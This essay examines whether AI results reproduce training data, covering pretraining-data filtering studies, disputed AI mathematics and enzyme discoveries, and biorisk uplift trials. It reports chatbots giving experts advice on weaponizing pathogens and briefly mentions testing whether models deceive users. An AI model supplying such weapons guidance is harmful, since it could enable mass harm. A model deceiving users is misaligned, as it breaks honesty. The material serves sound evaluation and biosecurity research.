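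The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on an Indian and an American medical exam. Their scores did not drop noticeably in subjects unrelated to biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. A language model rated the token-filtered models' free-form answers to common health questions about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Many of these answers had the right form but false content, such as one suggesting that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

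**How the effect grows with size.** To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. Let C be the computing used to train the filtered model, and C′ the computing that gives an unfiltered model the same prediction error. The slowdown is

C / C′

For the largest models, this was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

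The slowdown grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on medical text. Suppose the error falls as a·C^(−α) for unfiltered models and b·C^(−β) for filtered ones, with β smaller than α. Setting the two errors equal gives

C / C′ = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

The exponent of C is positive, so the slowdown keeps growing as long as both curves keep their shape.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is a difference in training compute, and doesn't mean the filtered model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so 7,000 times less compute means a model about 84 times smaller. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. Since the smallest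 model trained in the study had 61 million parameters, the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a curve beyond the data. The conclusion that token removal works much better than document filtering doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Within this range of sizes, larger models fell further behind, even though they are better at working things out and might be expected to make up for missing texts. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters.

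When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A filter can catch more of the material by also removing many doubtful cases, but the model then does worse at everything. An ability that remains after careless filtering is therefore weak evidence of generalization, because the model may have learned it from passages the filter missed.

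### Proteins and genomes

Protein models learn from sequences, as language models do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein model learns by predicting letters that researchers have hidden. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used such models for an unusually clean experiment in removing training data. Databases label proteins by the organism they come from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins without having to judge what each item was about, as they would with text.

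The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at predicting hidden letters in viral protein sequences, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models, as it had been with medical text. Filtering made almost no difference for other proteins.

They also tested whether the models could predict how a mutation affects a protein. The score was the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest and largest models.

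| Proteins in the test | Gain with viral proteins in the corpus | Gain without them |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

On viral proteins, the filtered models made 36% of the gain that the unfiltered ones made, even though they had never trained on a viral protein. So some of what a model learns from other organisms also applies to viruses. But the filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so part of the 36% may come from near-copies rather than general principles. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained each model only once.

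Removing only some groups of viruses from the training data lowered performance mostly on those groups. Most of the loss in the full experiment also came from a single family, the one on which the unfiltered models did best. An average over all viruses is therefore a poor measure of how much performance on any one family depended on that family's data.

Results for genome models are harder to interpret. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences from all domains of life, trained it without viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) confirmed that Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses had almost no correlation (0.034) with laboratory results. But they also found that the model's internal values still carried some relevant information,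 about as much as those of a protein model trained on viruses.

The comparison model works on proteins rather than DNA and differs from Evo 2 in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody can say how much ability the filter removed. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, also put the correlation at only around 0.2, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse.

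In several of these studies, further training restored some or all of what filtering had removed. This limits filtering as a safeguard, but it doesn't invalidate the causal test, which measures the model before anyone puts the material back.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tested models' knowledge of facts separately from their ability to use them. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, with the help of a language model, and asked each question with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand a technical passage, which a model can learn from text on any subject.

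Talkie shows the same division. It lacks most information about events after 1930, yet it handles language and numbers about as well as its twin and can make small changes to a program it is given. A specific fact usually appears in a small part of the corpus and can't be worked out from the rest, so removing that part removes the fact. A model can learn a little reading or arithmetic from each of thousands of unrelated texts, so no single subject is essential. The protein models fall in between, because viral proteins follow many of the same rules as other proteins but also have features of their own.

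The reproduction objection is therefore usually right about where a model's specific facts came from. It is much less convincing about skills that remain when researchers remove the whole subject from the training data, although in these small models they were often modest.

Filtering training data affects a model's tendencies differently from its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies that filtered out toxic text, such as abuse and hate speech. The filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive, so removing examples doesn't make abuse impossible. If so, removing stories about scheming machines might not stop a model from deceiving users in a test. If the deception persisted without those stories, that would count against the explanation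 that the model was only acting them out.

The ideal test of a claimed discovery would use a model whose training data ended before anyone knew the answer. Levine and colleagues cite a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. They propose similar tests with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. A cutoff date would remove the answer and every textbook, lecture and popular account based on it, which no keyword filter could do reliably. But the test needs a model capable of serious physics, and talkie is far from that. It also needs an almost perfectly clean corpus, since one modern preface in a physics book could reveal the answer.

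## Judging a claimed discovery

Since no model trained only on old text can yet do serious research, people who want to judge a claimed discovery have to reconstruct where it came from. It could have five sources:

| Source | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Published work that the model retrieved | A proof in an old journal | The same result in the literature |
| Published work that the model recombined | A known method applied to a problem nobody had solved with it | The ingredients in print, but not the combination |
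| Unpublished work in the training data | A draft that a researcher pasted into a chatbot | A dated draft, and records showing that the developer trained on it |
| Hints in the prompt | A suggestion to try a particular method | The full prompts |
| None of these | A missing idea that the model worked out itself | A thorough search that finds none of the others |

A discovery can draw on several of these at once. Nobody can directly observe that it drew on none of them, so the case for that depends on how hard people have looked for each one. Human researchers also make most of their discoveries by recombining published work, so finding a result's ingredients in print isn't enough to dismiss it as reproduction.

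### Evidence about the source

The easiest way to check a claimed discovery is to search the literature. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that his site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in already published papers, and Weil deleted his post.

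This refuted the claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems, but not the more modest claim that it could find papers the keeper of the list had missed, which is useful to mathematicians. Even when a literature search finds nothing, the result may have been published in another language or under different terminology.

A model's training cutoff can rule out later work as a source of a claimed discovery, unless the model was trained further on newer text or had web access during the task. The relevant date is that of the latest text available to the model through training or the web.

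Dated drafts show when someone had an idea, but not that the model read them. Similarity between a draft and the model's result may not show it either. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the model used the draft = prior odds × P(similarity | used) / P(similarity | not used)

If both sides started from the same published method, their results would probably look alike even without copying. If the probability of that similarity is, say, 0.9 with copying and 0.6 without, finding it multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.5. An odd mistake that appears in both results would be much stronger evidence. If its probability is 0.3 with copying and 0.01 without, finding it multiplies the odds by 30.

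The full prompts show whether the model was given hints, and logs record what it read, calculated and abandoned. A model that goes straight to the right answer may be recalling it. But logs can't rule out recall, because a model can use something from its training without mentioning it. "We lack reliable tools to trace how a model arrived at a given output," Vijay Keswani of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi told The Indian Express.

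When someone suspects that a model's result came from a particular draft, the most direct check is to search the training data for that draft, including paraphrases. Only the developer can allow this. Researchers could also repeat the attempt with the same prompts and tools but an earlier model, whose training ended before the draft existed. If the earlier model succeeds, the draft wasn't necessary, but if it fails, the cause may be either the missing draft or just a weaker model.

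A model does seem to have solved one Erdős problem, the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a construction that people had missed for eighty years. Sayan Ranu, also of the Indian Institute of Technology, told The Indian Express that the problem "had no answer to retrieve". If he is right, Weil's mistake can't have happened again, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the model drew on unpublished work. The mathematician Andreas Thom has asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations informed one of OpenAI's earlier results. An OpenAI researcher told him "that did not happen", but Thom said this left unclear whether OpenAI had trained on the conversations.

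### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same question arose in September 2026 over a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. Of the four official versions, A and B require a proof that the motion stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that it can break down under a smooth external force. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had proved C and D.

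Much of the method had already been published. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa constructed blowups by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. Each flow needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The remaining step was to keep the combined force smooth.

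Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on this for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The table combines the dates they and OpenAI have given. Lean is a programming language for checking proofs.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a breakthrough |
| August 22 | Their proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force passes a Lean check |
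| August 28 | OpenAI starts training its new model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems and starts its own attempt |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | A Lean version passes, and OpenAI contacts the pair |
| September 7 | Buckmaster releases the pair's results and a statement about OpenAI |
| September 8 | OpenAI releases its proof |

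OpenAI's agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved a different Euler problem, one with no external force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

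OpenAI gave the agents more than the problem statement. It encouraged them to try a variety of approaches and used Codex to collect the best insights from each group for later prompts. If those insights all came from the agents, as OpenAI says, the prompts coordinated the search without adding outside ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, also says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Buckmaster objects that Bubeck first spoke of "very little human input" and that this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, but outsiders would need to see them too.

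The rumor was also a hint. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about OpenAI's announcement, compares it to a rumor of a security flaw, which can be enough for someone to send agents to find the flaw. A hint is more useful the more it rules out. One that picks out one of n equally promising directions can reduce the search by a factor of n at most. Learning that C and D were the versions to try would have saved OpenAI about half its effort if it had otherwise divided its agents equally between proof and disproof, but it says it tried all four versions. The rumor's main effect was probably to make OpenAI willing to spend millions of dollars. A hint about how to keep the force smooth would have been far more useful.

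**Unpublished work.** Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether a hint of that kind had reached the model through Codex, either because it had trained on the pair's sessions or because it had access to them. In his statement, which Willison quotes, he says the pair had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI's staff told him that the model hadn't looked up user data. He says he got no answer when he asked again about training.

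OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It calls an influence through training unlikely but says it "cannot rule out" one, because "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" may have helped improve its models.

De-identified data has had names and other details that identify a person removed. The Indian Express points out that this doesn't necessarily remove the ideas. For example, a mathematical proof can remain intact after its author's name is deleted. However, "data derived from their usage" could mean much less, such as a record of which answers users accepted. OpenAI hasn't made clear what its process removes or keeps.

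Whether OpenAI can train on a user's data also depends on the type of account. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while users of personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. TNW lists three facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. The logs could show whether agents found the drafts during the attempt. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access. But only training records could show whether the model had learned from the drafts beforehand.

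The dates leave this possibility open. OpenAI began training the model after the pair had their Euler proof, and it gave the agents a further-trained version partway through the attempt. Whether sessions from August could have entered the training data in time depends on how quickly OpenAI collects and processes such data. If they did, they might have had more influence than their small share of the data suggests, because models in experiments with leaked test questions forgot early material as they trained on new text.

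**Similarity.** The Euler results are clearly different, because the pair's fluid has a force acting on it and OpenAI's doesn't. Bubeck says the methods were also totally different. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", but Buckmaster disputes this, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* A general similarity would be weak evidence of a leak, since both groups relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Mathematicians could learn more by comparing how each proof keeps the force smooth, because that step wasn't in print.

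Buckmaster told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" knew more about his work than they admitted. He said "they" could mean the agents. Nobody has shown that the model learned from his drafts, but neither OpenAI nor any published audit has ruled it out.

### What the Lean check covers

Few mathematicians doubt the theorem, because the Lean version passed. But this doesn't prove that the argument in OpenAI's 166-page paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function N⁻¹F, which the proof constructs from another function F:

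‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Here ‖·‖ₖ is the largest value of a function or any of its derivatives up to order k. The closest statement in the Lean code has m + 5 instead of m + 4. It is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F. For a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues show how a wrong proof could get a valid certificate, though they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but with the expression wrongly factored as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for this proof in Lean, ChatGPT wrote a correct one instead.

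Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, so anyone looking for traces of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts should examine both. Having two proofs isn't much evidence against copying, because the known differences are in technical estimates, which could vary even if both proofs followed the same borrowed plan.

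### Anthropic's enzymes

Later in September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new biological system in jumbo phages, a group of viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a nearby array of genes for RNA molecules. Anthropic calls these enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

According to Scripps News, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA sequences. They picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and filed a report for human review. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

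Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that he first found them in 2022. He says the group identified the RNA array more than a year before the announcement, helped by data from a 2022 experiment that Claude's agents also used. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and his group had shared the unpublished analysis too. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirms that he and Mestre have discussed these systems for years. This is good evidence that Mestre knew about the system first, but not that Claude learned about it from him.

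Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This denial is stronger than OpenAI's, which left open an influence through training, but so far no one outside Anthropic has confirmed it. If it is true and also covers uploaded files and data derived from conversations, Mestre's drafts weren't in Claude's training data.

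Published work may have contributed to Claude's result. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application on several reverse transcriptases, including his. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so Claude could have read this one in training or during the search. If the application lists only the enzymes, it wouldn't have revealed the RNA array, which Anthropic says was part of Claude's key contribution.

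Mestre told CNN that he can't show that Anthropic took his work, but he now finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but didn't publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin says four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. One of them might have heard about the system from colleagues and chosen examples that favored it, even unintentionally. There is no direct evidence of this, but the full prompts would help test it.

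Claude may also have found the system independently. The agents and Mestre's group used some of the same data, and he says, "Everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things." He doubts that agents could have found such a rare system so quickly, because its RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequences. But 950 agents working for 21 hours amounts to more than two years of continuous work by one agent.

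A rerun would be much more practical here than for Navier–Stokes. Anthropic could repeat the search with an earlier Claude whose training ended before Mestre's group shared the RNA array. The logs of the original search should also show why the agents chose those 20 candidates out of 3,500.

### Credit and capability

Credit for a discovery depends on who had an idea first and how much others relied on it, and assigning credit does not settle what the model can do. OpenAI recognizes Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the forced Euler problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the proof as the work of mathematicians and AI models together.

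Suppose the model had learned everything in Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. They had a verified result for fluids without viscosity and an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they hadn't solved the official problem. The model would still have completed a step that two experts with AI tools had not. That would be poor evidence of originality but good evidence that the model can finish hard work once others have supplied the main ideas. A company worried that a competitor might complete its half-finished research would care more about that ability than about originality.

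The result shows what 10,000 agents could do with a large budget and staff who redirected them, and the proof covers only the version of the problem that includes a force. In another article, Scientific American notes that many experts had imagined the problem without a force, and that it isn't clear whether the method could work without one.

The enzyme result would lose more of its value as evidence if Claude had learned about the RNA array from Mestre's drafts. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the "real shift" was that the AI had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data. If the drafts were in its training data, Claude might only have recognized what Mestre had already found interesting. The search would still show that agents can write their own software, explore billions of sequences and retrieve relevant experimental data. Even without a leak, the result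 is evidence that Claude found a pattern, not that it explained one, because nobody has yet determined what the biological system does.

A single leaked draft matters less when a model produces many results. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems it attempted, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. One researcher's drafts can't explain results across so many fields, though drafts from many researchers might explain some of them.

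Buckmaster argues that AI companies may also have access to research proposals, because reviewers may use language models to summarize them. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports that he now avoids entering ideas he considers original into AI tools. If other researchers do the same, future AI discoveries will be less likely to come from unpublished drafts.

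## Biological knowledge: what a model adds to the internet

In biology, people use the reproduction objection to argue about policy. They say that a model can describe dangerous laboratory work only because scientists have already published it, so the model adds nothing that a determined person couldn't find online. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a version of the reproduction objection, saying that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

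A model's answers could enable harm even if they reflect public information. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare what people achieve with and without a model.

### What the training data holds and what it lacks

The objection is mostly right that a model's biological facts come from its training data. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) lists scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology among the material that models learn from. Textbooks and laboratory protocols are also widely available online. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered such documents out of a training corpus, the small models they trained on it had much less specialist knowledge.

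Published papers, however, usually report the experiment that worked and include little about the failed attempts before it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, points out that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. It warns that tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss these. A model that learned its biology largely from papers probably has the same gap.

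Biologists call the missing know-how tacit knowledge. Anthropic uses the term for both skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye when a reaction is ready, and received wisdom, such as a step that everyone in a laboratory knows but nobody wrote into the protocol. A model could learn an unwritten step from a forum where someone asked why an experiment had failed, but text is a poor way to teach visual judgment or manual skill.

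Even a complete protocol doesn't include the reason one person's experiment failed, so a model has to generalize to diagnose that failure correctly.

### Why the internet is the right comparison

Researchers measure uplift as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success | model and internet) − P(success | internet alone)

Both probabilities have to refer to the same task, the same kind of person and the same amount of time. The formula doesn't include the origin of the model's text, so a model that only repeats published papers still has positive uplift if people fail to find or understand those papers by themselves. Even a new method provides no uplift if none of the model's users can carry it out. Uplift can be negative if the model gives bad advice to people who would have found better advice online.

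According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics argued that language models couldn't give bad actors any knowledge that search engines didn't already offer. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, replied that getting all the information together in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Anthropic adds that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

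Search engine users also have to know what to ask, and a beginner may not. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot, told the New York Times that it "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Relman is an expert and had no comparison group, so his experience suggests how a model might help a user but not how much.

Suppose success requires a person to find the right information, recognize that it is right, and act on it. The table uses invented probabilities for two tasks, one with fairly hard laboratory work and one with very hard work. In both, the model supplies no new facts and only helps the person find and recognize the right information.

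| Task and resources | Find | Recognize | Carry out | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, internet alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Hard, with model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Very hard, internet alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Very hard, with model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.6% |

Using only public information, the model roughly triples the success rate on both tasks, which adds 11 percentage points on the hard task and about 1 point on the very hard one. A study can therefore mislead by reporting only the ratio, which can make a small change look large, or only the difference, which can hide a large relative change. People can also try more than once, which raises both probabilities.

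### Planning on paper

*Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), a set of slides by a genetic engineer at MIT, summarizes two studies from January 2024 that made this comparison for planning. OpenAI gave 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students an hour each for five research tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. RAND, an American research organization, gave teams of three with mixed expertise seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work, to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Eight experts graded the plans.

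Neither study found a significant difference, but Esvelt notes that OpenAI's study didn't establish that the two groups were equivalent. Showing that a model adds nothing requires an estimate precise enough to rule out any uplift worth worrying about, and a nonsignificant result may only mean that the estimate was imprecise. In RAND's study, a separate team with expertise in language models and cybersecurity did best. Esvelt attributes this to the team's security mindset, but its skill at using the model may also explain the result, and one team isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

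Anthropic later ran similar trials with newer models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

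Both groups could read the same public papers, so this result is evidence that a model can add something to them. Better models probably explain most of the change since 2024, although the studies also differed in design. Anthropic itself calls trials like this imperfect proxies for real attempts, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

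Developers now rely heavily on tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about troubleshooting experiments. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model.

A troubleshooting question is harder to look up than a question about a fact, because the answer may not be on any single page. The best evidence for this is how badly experts did on the test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% when SecureBio gave them portions of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says that experts used for comparison on this and similar tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except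 language models and colleagues. Virologists would have scored higher if a quick search could find the answers.

The scoring also keeps scores low. Each question in these tests has between 4 and 10 statements, and a person has to pick out all the true ones and no others. Someone who guesses at random on n statements succeeds with probability

(1/2)ⁿ

which is about 6% for 4 statements and 0.1% for 10. Partial knowledge earns nothing. An expert who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 0.8⁷ of the time, or 21%. So a score of 22% doesn't mean that experts are ignorant of four-fifths of their subject.

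Language models do much better. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55–61% for the latest models as of spring 2026. If the seven statements in each question are independent, those scores would correspond to about 92–93% accuracy on each statement, compared with about 80% for the experts. The models still lead by this measure, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

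These scores are good evidence that a model can supply practical advice that specialists with a search engine often can't find in half an hour. The model may still be combining material from its training data, such as scattered forum posts and troubleshooting guides, but that makes no difference to uplift. However, the test doesn't measure uplift, because it compares models with experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack.

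Scores from different reports may not be comparable. Beam answered only the questions without images, which excluded 172 of the 279 questions in the version of the test its developer used. Hindustan Times reports that the full test has 322 questions.

### Whether words can replace experience

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, dispute the view, reassuring to many people, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge and can't be learned from text. They studied a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, along with past efforts to document work on viruses. From these cases they listed the factors that make technical projects succeed and that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three 2024 models about a virology procedure, judged the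 guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. No novice followed the guidance in a laboratory, and no one compared the dialogues with the internet. In the Norwegian case, the man succeeded without a language model, which also weakens the argument for uplift in one respect. If a motivated amateur can learn practical work from written sources, both probabilities in the formula go up, and the difference between them may stay small.

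*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) similarly argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and warns biosecurity professionals not to rely too much on inexperience as a protection. If this is right, society is more vulnerable than many people think, with or without AI.

A small pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 is consistent with this. Eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. A model can add little when nearly everyone succeeds with the internet alone, so researchers needed a larger trial with harder tasks.

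### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run by the non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

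The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. They gave participants goals but no methods or training on the equipment. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The researchers' preregistered main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The paper reports several of the results below as ratios and differences, from which the counts can be calculated.

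| Task | Model and internet (77 people) | Internet alone (76 people) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | +13.6 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | −2.8 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | +6.3 |
| Measuring liquids (preliminary task) | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | +4.2 |
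| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | +3.8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference on that task was larger (79.7% against 62.5%), with a P value of 0.025, but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

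The percentages for the main outcome rest on nine completions in total. If one more person in the model group had finished, the rates would have been nearly equal, and with two more the model group would have been ahead. The organizers' own report, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points.

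Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, much higher than they saw. At the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. The interval includes moderate harm, no effect and more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is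 still a better guide to the size of the effect than the main outcome, because it uses far more successes than the main outcome's nine. It suggests that a small benefit is more likely than none and that a very large one is unlikely.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models reached the step than people without them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over.

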